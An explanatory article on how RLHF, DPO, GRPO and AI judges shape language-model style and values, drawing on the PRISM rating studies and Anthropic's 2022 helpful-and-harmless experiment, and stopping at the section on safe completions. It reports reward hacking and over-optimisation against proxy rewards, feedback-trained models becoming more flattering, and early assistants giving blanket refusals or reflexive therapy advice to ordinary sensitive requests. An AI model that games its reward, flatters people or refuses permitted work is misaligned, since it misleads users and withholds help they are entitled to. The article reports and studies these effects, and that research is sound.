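# Training language models for style and values with human feedback

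## How feedback training changes a model built to predict text

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two stages. During pre-training, an optimiser adjusts the program's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the program predicts each next piece of text in an enormous body of existing writing about as well as it can. The result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

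Much of post-training relies on feedback. People, or language models standing in for them, compare or score replies, and training then makes the highly rated kinds of reply more common. Developers use feedback to get correct and safe answers, and also to get traits, meaning qualities of manner and outlook such as warmth, humour, neutrality on political questions, variety and good character. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in much the same way whichever trait a developer wants.

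### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

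Pre-training uses a single penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many questions about boiling an egg, and nine in ten get a plain instruction while one in ten gets a joke. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the plain continuation a probability of 0.9 and the joke 0.1. A model that always answered plainly would incur a large penalty whenever the joke turned up, and one that joked half the time would incur a higher penalty on the plain answers. Training moves real models close to the ideal probabilities, so a base model approximately reproduces the mix of styles in its data. The surrounding text can shift the mix (a page that looks like a comedy forum makes a joke more likely). The penalty doesn't favor funny answers over dull ones or true answers over popular ones.

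That is a problem for an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should have information about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### Imitation, then comparison

The usual first step after pre-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good replies and continue training the model on those replies, using the same next-token penalty as in pre-training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) notes that when each prompt has one target reply, the penalty is lowest if the model gives that reply all of the probability.

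SFT requires someone to write the reply, which is difficult for a trait like humour because many people who can tell which of two jokes is funnier cannot write a good one. Rafailov and colleagues note more generally that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. SFT also gives a developer no way to mark a reply as bad, or as slightly worse than another.

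RLHF therefore adds comparisons. The SFT model produces two replies to one prompt, and a person picks the better one. The two replies and that choice make up a preference pair. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can express human preferences about replies as a precise formula, so preference data has to stand in for one.

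Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each reply has a hidden score r and that people choose between replies A and B with the following probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A response that scores one unit higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two units higher wins about 88%. These rates depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

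Because the assumption gives each reply one score for everybody, the scores can't distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are nearly indifferent. Suppose 55 out of 100 raters enjoy a reply's dry wit and the other 45 find it cold. The fitted gap is 0.2 in favour of the witty reply, the same as if all 100 raters found the two replies nearly equal and each had a 55% chance of choosing the witty one.

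People cannot score the millions of replies that training produces, so developers train a reward model to do it. They commonly start from a copy of the SFT model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on the preference pairs. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred reply two units above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two units below. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score replies that no person has read.

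### The objective and its optimum

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The algorithm has to estimate from sampled replies which changes would raise the score. It can't trace the score back through the text with calculus, as ordinary training does, because a reply is a series of discrete choices. The early RLHF papers mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm.

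Maximising the score alone would be unwise, since the reward model has only seen replies of the kind the SFT model produces. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty on this divergence keeps the model close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety by preventing the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

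β sets the price. A larger β means a stronger pull back towards the starting model. (Papers differ on this. Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse, so that their larger values mean a weaker pull; the values below follow the other convention.)

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible distribution is

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β), renormalised

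where "renormalised" means dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula explains a good deal about how feedback training behaves, and a small example is enough to see it. Take the egg question again and pretend that only two replies exist, a plain one with probability 0.9 and a witty one with probability 0.1. Let the witty reply earn one more unit of reward. With β at 0.5, the exponential multiplies the witty reply's weight by exp(2), about 7.4. That gives 0.74 against 0.9, and the witty reply's share is 0.74 / 1.64, or about 45%.

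| β | Factor on the witty reply | Plain | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-unit gap in reward means that 73% of them would choose the witty reply, yet its share of the output ranges from 23% to nearly 100%. How often the trained model jokes depends on β and on how often it joked before training, as well as on what people like. Dierking and colleagues stress that as the pull back toward the original model weakens, even a small gap in reward makes the model nearly certain to give the higher-reward reply. For example, if two replies start out equally likely, 55% of raters prefer one of them, and β is 0.05, the preferred reply ends up with about 98% of the output.

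The penalty has a substantial effect at moderate values of β. With β at 0.5, a model that always joked would get the full unit of reward but incur a penalty of 1.15, giving it a lower net score than the unchanged model. Joking 45% of the time gives the highest net score.

Starting probabilities matter too, because the formula only reweights replies the model could already produce. At β = 0.25, the same reward that raises the witty reply from 10% to 86% would raise it to only about 5% if it had started at 0.1%. This is one reason to run SFT first, since imitating a few jokes can make a style common enough for feedback to amplify.

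In practice, training only approximates the optimum. It stops after a limited number of steps, and the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes answers about eggs funnier may also affect answers about funerals. Dierking and colleagues therefore count both extra training steps and a weaker pull back toward the starting point as added pressure on the model.

### Shortcuts: DPO, GRPO and AI judges

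Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the optimum formula to solve for the reward. If the trained model's probabilities equal the starting probabilities times exp(reward/β), then the reward must equal β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. In the egg example at β = 0.5, the witty reply went from 0.1 to 0.45 and the plain one from 0.9 to 0.55. The log-ratios are about 1.5 and −0.5, and multiplying the difference of 2 by β gives 1, the original reward gap. A developer can therefore fit the language model directly to preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with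 larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. It beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. A drawback is that basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not sample and score new replies as the model changes.

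Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the reinforcement learning but does without the second network that PPO trains. That network estimates the score a prompt would normally get, which is needed because some prompts get high scores whatever the reply, so a score of 3 means little alone. GRPO instead samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's spread. If four replies score 2, 1, 1 and 0, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly alone. Because GRPO relies on differences among the sampled replies, a prompt contributes nothing when they all score the same, and GRPO cannot reinforce a kind of humour that never appears in the samples. Dividing by the spread also lets tiny differences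 in the judge's scores count as much as large ones, so scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same push as 2, 1, 1 and 0.

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a person. The idea is nearly as old as RLHF for chatbots. Rafailov and colleagues already described work in which people wrote only a rubric and a model labelled replies for qualities such as harmlessness. AI judges are cheap and quick, and developers use them both to produce rewards and to measure results. For example, Dierking and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna place free-form answers on a seven-point scale between two opposed values.

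A language model's ability to judge a quality in text is separate from its ability to produce text with that quality. In pilot work reported in *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Two of the models had written the AI messages. No model labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any of five prompt wordings, and the two that had written them identified at most 7% and 14% of their own. The confidence ratings were more informative than the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked an AI message above a human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the wording, compared with 50% for guessing. The smallest model's ratings were worse than guessing. A developer who wants an AI to judge style would do well to check its judgments against people's first, and to ask it for a graded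 score.

A model trained with these methods still runs as it did before: it takes in the text so far, assigns probabilities to the next token and emits one token at a time. The reward model and the AI judge are used only during training. Feedback training shapes the model's parameters by rewarding the quality of the whole reply, whereas pre-training and SFT reward matching the next token of some existing text. It still changes replies by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. If the plain answer about the egg begins with "Place" and the witty one with "Ideally", then raising the probability of the witty answer from 10% to 45% mostly means raising the probability of "Ideally" as the first token.

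### From a trait to a target

To train a model towards a trait, developers define the trait, judge replies against the definition, turn the judgements into rewards, and optimise the model for those rewards. For example, a developer might define humour as making the reader smile without getting in the way of the answer. The judge could be a panel of raters who compare pairs of replies, or an AI model with the definition in its prompt. The judgements can be used to train a reward model or used directly as scores. Finally, the developer optimises the model with PPO, GRPO or DPO, although DPO combines the reward and optimisation steps.

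Errors can enter at every step. The definition leaves out kinds of humour that its writer did not think of. The raters, perhaps reading quickly, reward whatever looks like a joke, and they may also like a reply for its length or formatting. The reward model learns whichever features best predict the raters' choices, including exclamation marks. Optimisation therefore maximises a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the trait. In his lecture slides, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", since it measures agreement with data that itself captures human preferences incompletely.

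A slightly inaccurate proxy may be good enough for measuring a model that nobody has trained against it, but training against it favours the replies it overrates. Suppose one reply in a thousand has some quirk, such as a stock pun, that leads the reward model to overrate it by three units, while all other replies score the same. By the formula for the optimum, training with β at 1 raises the quirky replies from 0.1% to about 2% of the output, which few users would notice. With β at 0.25, they make up more than 99%. The reward model is the same in both cases, and its average error on ordinary replies is tiny.

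Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the proxy without having the trait the proxy stands for. It requires no cunning, despite the name, because the optimiser makes any behaviour that scores well more likely.

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they have to keep judging the model's replies throughout training. The 2023 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a synthetic set-up instead. A fixed "gold standard" reward model replaced the humans and labelled the data for a second, proxy reward model. The paper then tracked the gold score during optimisation against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling many replies and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. Optimising the proxy too far can lower the gold score. The relation between the amount of optimisation and the gold score followed a different curve for each method,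 and the curves' coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. A gold-standard model is much more consistent than a group of people, so the exact curves may not carry over to real raters. The general pattern has held up well enough for Lambert to teach as a rule that a proxy always breaks down if it is optimised hard enough.

### The "just style" dispute

RLHF had an early reputation as "just style transfer". On this view, the base model already has all the capabilities it will ever have, and feedback only changes how it presents them. Zhou and colleagues proposed a scholarly version in 2023, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users.

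Respectable evidence supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, report that Zhou and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to make a base model follow instructions well, and that other researchers got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt and no training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that the changes from fine-tuning concentrate in the first tokens of a reply and in tokens that mark style. That fits the egg example, where most of the difference between plain and witty came from the opening word.

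Lambert gives two answers to this criticism. First, he argues that style is valuable in itself and closely tied to the information it conveys. People buy books that retell what they could have read elsewhere, and he cites the bestseller *Sapiens* as an example. Second, he argues that good RLHF also raises scores on widely used evaluations. His example is Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, which did extremely well on Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of competing models. He credits their more entertaining personality, with replies that were shorter and cleverer than those of other models at the time.

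The Arena example supports the first point better than the second. If users vote for a model because it is more fun, that is good evidence that people value the style, but rather weak evidence that the model can do anything new. Lambert also acknowledges that developers often took this training too far. Many models of 2023 and 2024 got very high scores on automatic chat leaderboards, which use an AI judge, without matching gains on tests that are harder to game. Qwen's developers reported that DPO improved human ratings of their early models but lowered benchmark results. Longer answers raised scores so reliably that two of the evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added a correction for length.

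Lambert prints two explanations of RLHF from 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models with the same base, one trained with SFT only and the other with DPO as well. The SFT reply is four paragraphs of prose. The DPO reply is longer, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges, even though the developers used a form of DPO that controls for length. The information is broadly similar, as Lambert says, but only the DPO reply explains how a system can infer a reward from comparisons between pairs, which is central to the method. The SFT reply just mentions preferences in a list of feedback types. One pair of samples is weak evidence, but it suggests that a change in layout can come with a change in what the reply explains.

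People disagree about the hypothesis partly because "knowledge" and "superficial" are vague. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to fix this by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task. If a few kilobytes of examples, prompt or extra parameters suffice, nearly all the needed information was already in the model. For Olmo 3 32B, an open model, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) was enough to reach 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the untouched base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. They say some critics, including Lambert, take the hypothesis to mean that a little training should bring a model to its best performance, and object that it usually doesn't. They respond by including the target score in the definition, because a short program may reach a high score but not the best one.

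The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed programs of around 6 gigabytes before its mathematics score stopped improving. For the post-trained models, anything beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training therefore seems to make existing ability easy to reach. But SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is a lot for a change of format, and Lambert could fairly cite it in support of his view. The gain can't be attributed to preference training alone, because post-training also included imitation and, as the researchers acknowledge, training data for the tasks in the test. Those tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, which all have checkable answers, so the experiment didn't measure how long a program is needed to produce a quality such as humor.

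Laubrock compared the internal activations and answers of six open base models with those of their post-trained versions. On German texts, some written by people and some by AI, simple classifiers that read the activations could separate the two kinds well. The models' own answers did not separate them well, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On a different task, judging whether statements containing a negation are true, several base models answered badly although their activations encoded the truth almost perfectly, and there post-training repaired the answers. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the model turned what it represented into an answer, which is largely what the superficial view predicts. However, in the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, the shift in the authorship answers arose during SFT and involved the network's early layers,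 not only the last.

If that picture is right, "just style" is a fair guess about where a model's knowledge comes from, but it understates how much the training matters, because a model that has the right information and gives the wrong answer is of little use to the person asking. Laubrock also tested how little added data it takes to change a model's answers. He added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data and left the rest unchanged. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages were reversed.

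## What people reward when they rate replies: the PRISM ratings

The reward in RLHF starts with people's judgements of replies. PRISM is one of the few datasets that also record what those people said they wanted beforehand. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and had them talk to 21 language models between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Two groups of about 300, one in Britain and one in the US, roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. The sample as a whole leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

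The models also date from 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 2 and small open models such as Zephyr 7B), so the ratings show what people thought of that year's chatbots. Researchers are still analysing the ratings, and the most detailed study appeared in October 2026.

### How PRISM works

Participants first completed a survey in which they used sliders to score how important it was that a model be factual, helpful, well written, safe and creative, that it cover several viewpoints, and that it reflect their own values. They scored each attribute separately instead of ranking them, so they could rate everything as important, and many rated nearly everything that way. Helpfulness, factuality and good writing averaged between 87 and 90 out of 100. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, and participants disagreed widely about it.

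Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards the participant scored the winning reply on the attributes from the survey, scored how much each had mattered to the choice, and wrote a comment.

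Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from swaying the raters. This only partly worked, since longer replies still scored higher in their check on style. Replies with numbered items or a closing question also scored higher. Refusals scored lower, as did replies with phrases like "As an AI", though to a lesser degree. Together, these features explained just 6% of the variation in scores.

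### What the raters rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the opening round of each conversation: 29,347 replies from the 21 models, with ratings from 1,396 people. They computed twelve features from the text of each reply. Seven were stand-ins for the surveyed attributes. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and measured how close the reply was in meaning to the prompt for helpfulness. The other five were properties the survey didn't cover: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and the language of refusals and disclaimers.

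The analysis compared replies only with other replies to the same message from the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result. It also adjusted for which model wrote each reply and where the reply appeared on the screen. The table shows how much the rating changes, in points out of 100, when a feature rises by one standard deviation (the typical spread among replies to one prompt) and the other features stay the same.

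| Feature of the reply | Surveyed attribute it stands for | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Coherence | good writing | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | safety | +0.05 |

Together, the five unsurveyed features explained at least as much as the seven stand-ins, but the difference was small. Model identity and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation among replies to the same prompt. This rose to 22.6% with the seven stand-ins added, 23.1% with the five other features added instead, and 25.6% with all twelve, so these measures still miss most of what made people prefer one reply to another.

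People may not like length for its own sake, since a longer reply usually has more in it. Longer replies still scored higher when both replies came from the same model, as they did in later turns of the conversation, but the effect there was only 1.84 points. On controversial topics, raters rewarded length more and punished refusal language less. This seems reasonable, since a disclaimer is more forgivable in an answer about abortion than in one about an everyday topic.

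### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen and colleagues found that people who placed an attribute, such as factuality, relatively high in the survey gave barely any extra weight to the text measure that stood in for it. The average extra weight was 0.09 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The stand-ins were poor measures of what participants had in mind, so the results are weak evidence that people don't know what they want. Readers found longer replies noticeably more factual, but not replies dense with numbers and capitalised words. Lists made a reply seem more helpful, and refusal language made it seem less helpful.

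The researchers therefore tried a second measure, based on how well other participants thought a given model did on the attribute. This time, people who gave factuality a relatively high priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found factual, and the same was true for most of the other attributes. The average extra weight rose to 0.93 points. A third measure, which combined all twelve text features according to how well they predicted people's impressions, gave a value between the other two, at 0.42.

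The match between priorities and marks is specific to the attribute, even though the models' marks on the seven attributes were highly correlated. When the researchers paired each priority with the marks for a different attribute, the average effect fell to −0.06, so the match doesn't just come from some models getting high marks for everything. Some of the improvement may come only from averaging over many raters, which gives a steadier measure than a word count on a single reply. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

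Both findings can be true at once, which is awkward for anyone training a model. A rater who sincerely wants facts may choose the reply that seems more factual and, in doing so, choose the longer one. Asking raters for their reasons doesn't reveal this, because the reasons participants gave closely followed their impressions of the winning reply and had almost no relation to its measured features.

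Participants' own words were more informative about length. Search rules found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones, though the true shares are higher because the rules missed most indirect requests. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who complained about length in every other conversation would give it no positive weight. The seven relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information. Developers who want to know how long answers should be would learn more by asking people about length than about values.

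### Knowing the individual rater

Even in PRISM's US sample, the best-liked model had only a 45% chance of winning an opening round. If people want different things, a model of each person's taste should predict their choices better than a model of everyone's. Chen and colleagues measured how much personal information helps. Their baseline was a simple model fitted to other people's ratings, and it put 65.8% of reply pairs in the right order. Adding the most useful personal information raised that accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while adding demographic details and past experience with AI lowered it. Replacing the baseline with a more flexible model, still without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

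People's tastes do differ. The estimated weight on length varied enough between participants that, if it follows a bell curve, about 9% of them would give longer replies lower ratings. But six conversations are too few to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of the conversations, the two sets of estimates were nearly unrelated. The figure of 0.13 therefore applies to short histories and these particular methods, and isn't a limit on what an assistant could learn from years of use.

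Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested the same question by training models and letting people talk to them. They brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, in September 2025. Shown the description of good AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Each participant then talked, without knowing which was which, to four assistants:

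| Assistant | Share of first-reply choices | Later rating, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22.0% | – |
| Same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 points |
| Same, plus a learned code for each participant | 31.8% | +5.78 points |
| Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 points |

Training on everyone's ratings accounted for three-quarters of the gain in the later ratings, and the personal code accounted for the rest. The difference between the two trained models was statistically significant on the rating scale but not when participants ranked the four assistants. Describing the user in the prompt, as commercial products typically do to personalise replies, did worse than doing nothing, largely because those replies were shorter.

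Raters' choices are hard to predict partly because they are not very consistent. Participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their top-rated and top-ranked conversations matched only 68.8% of the time. No description of a person could perfectly predict choices this variable. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the actual transcripts, it picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, far below 68.8% but above the 25% expected from guessing. It did get the overall order of the four assistants nearly right, so simulated users may be adequate for comparing models but poor for personalising them.

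### Other datasets reward other things

PRISM's raters are one group judging one kind of reply. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared their preferences with votes cast in the summer of 2024 on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and with MultiPref, in which experts and non-experts judged the same pairs of replies. An AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided which reply in each pair showed more of a trait, and the researchers checked how often people had preferred that reply.

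Each trait's reported "strength" is between −1 and 1. It is the product of how far people's choices agree with the trait beyond chance and the share of pairs in which the replies differ on the trait.

| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Numbered lists | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

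All three groups preferred less concise replies, but the preference was much weaker among Arena's voters, who were also indifferent to politeness. The other two groups rewarded it.

PRISM's replies were about 50 words long and rarely used bold text, so the two replies differed in how much bold they used in only 2% of pairs. In those pairs, raters chose the reply with more bold about two-thirds of the time, more often than Arena's voters did. A reward model trained on PRISM would still learn very little about bold text, because it would see so few examples.

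The three datasets differ in their prompts, models and raters, so the table doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the raters. MultiPref allows a cleaner comparison between raters because they all judged the same replies. Experts rewarded longer answers with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32, non-experts with 0.37, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an AI judge, with 0.38. A developer who replaces experts with an AI judge should expect somewhat longer answers. The politeness figures deserve some caution because two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether politeness was relevant to a pair of replies.

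### When a user's values and style preferences conflict

A personalised system could give its reward model a description of the user and have it choose the reply that suits them. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models do this. They built 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, with 16 sets of style preferences (long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, warm or cold). For each prompt, taken from PRISM, GPT-4o wrote replies on opposite sides of the question, then rewrote every reply in the different styles. Two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges then had to choose the reply that fitted the user.

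The best model chose correctly no more than 75% of the time when given the full profile, which held about 200 statements about values and four about style. Accuracy was over 99% with only the relevant facts, partly because the researchers had kept only test items that GPT-4.1 answered correctly with those facts alone. The drop is still informative, because the full profile contains the same facts along with many irrelevant ones.

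In some pairs, one reply matched only the user's values and the other matched only their preferred style. When the instructions gave neither priority, all six models favoured the style match, by an average of 33 percentage points, which means they chose it about two times in three. For example, a devout user who likes short answers would more often get the short secular reply than the long religious one. The preference for style remained when the researchers cut the values down to four statements as well, so the imbalance in the profiles doesn't explain it.

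Whether this is a mistake depends on the user. PRISM's participants gave "reflects my values" an average importance of only 54, so many real people might also choose the reply that reads well over the one that agrees with them. Others clearly would not, and artificial users can't be asked which they would choose. Even without a user profile, the reward models tended to favor formal, difficult prose, and most favored long replies, though Gemini 2.5 Flash favored concise ones.

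### What training on ratings does to style

PRISM-X gives the most direct evidence, because the same model answered the same people before and after training on ratings. The average first reply grew from 306 to 355 characters, even though the training data came from models instructed to be brief. Each extra 100 characters multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose a reply. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings shrank considerably, while the personalised one kept a significant lead. The trained models were also somewhat more flattering and more specific, the quality raters valued most after adjusting for length.

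Leaderboards have the same problem, because a model can climb by writing in the style that voters like. Arena's operators introduced a correction for length and formatting in August 2024 and one for sentiment in April 2025. A correction of this kind adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A's reply − length of B's)

Here γ is the effect of length across all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time (a log-odds of 0.41) and A's replies are always 100 words longer. If 100 extra words add 0.41 to the log-odds on their own, the two models get equal scores. The formula treats formatting the same way. It can only correct for features that someone included, and it removes credit for any useful content in the extra words. It also changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on the preference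 for longer replies.

A chatbot's style on a leaderboard can be very different from that of the released product, as it was with Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the model for public download on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version was competing on Arena, and users noticed that the two did not sound alike. The public can no longer use the experimental version, but Arena published a set of its replies. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the results. The Arena version was more verbose and more enthusiastic in nearly every pair. On a scale from −1 to 1, it scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm and −0.75 for concision.

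Arena's voters had shown only a slight preference for enthusiasm, with a strength of 0.03 in the 2024 data. Heavy training on such votes could explain the lively manner of Meta's Arena model, since training magnifies small preferences when the pull back towards the starting model is weak. But Meta could also have aimed for that manner directly, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. The model people voted on had a very different manner from the one they could download.

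Developers don't have to follow the votes. The updated edition of *Feedback Forensics* compares later models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat used far more bold text than GPT-4o (0.69), but its successor, GPT-5.1-Chat, used far less than GPT-4o (−0.50) and was much less verbose (−0.85). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more bold text than GPT-4o (0.68) and was more verbose (0.59). A Claude model that labelled the same replies gave similar figures.

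## Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as competing rewards

PRISM's participants gave each reply a single rating for everything they liked and disliked about it. A developer who wants to adjust traits separately needs a separate signal for each one and a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022 with helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Anthropic's 2022 experiment

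In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), paid workers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task, the workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

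To see how much the traits conflicted, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. This isn't surprising, because when someone asks for help with a robbery, the most helpful reply is usually also the most harmful, and a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons will score it higher.

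Mixing the data largely solved this for big reward models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard. When they raised the weight of the harmlessness data in training from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The conflict came back during reinforcement learning. Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. A model can quickly learn to get a very good harmlessness score with replies like "I can't answer that", but there is no such shortcut to helpfulness. The assistant's harmlessness scores ended up at the extreme top of the range in the training data while its helpfulness scores were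 still ordinary. The penalty for moving away from the starting model did little to prevent this, because Bai and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.001, which they thought might make the penalty pointless.

They put much of the blame on their own labels. Because workers picked the worse reply, the model learned what to avoid but little about how to answer a harmful request well. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They had earlier tried having workers pick the better reply, but this went badly because workers found it confusing to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at the same time. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. Workers who compared the finished models found the one trained on both traits still very helpful, and much less harmful than the one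 trained on helpfulness alone. Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness.

### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal remained the usual response to harmful requests for several years, but it depends on guessing what the user intends. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that this can fail badly. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the dry, engineering-style question and refused the blunter one.

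OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. During SFT, the model imitates three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

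reward = helpfulness × safety

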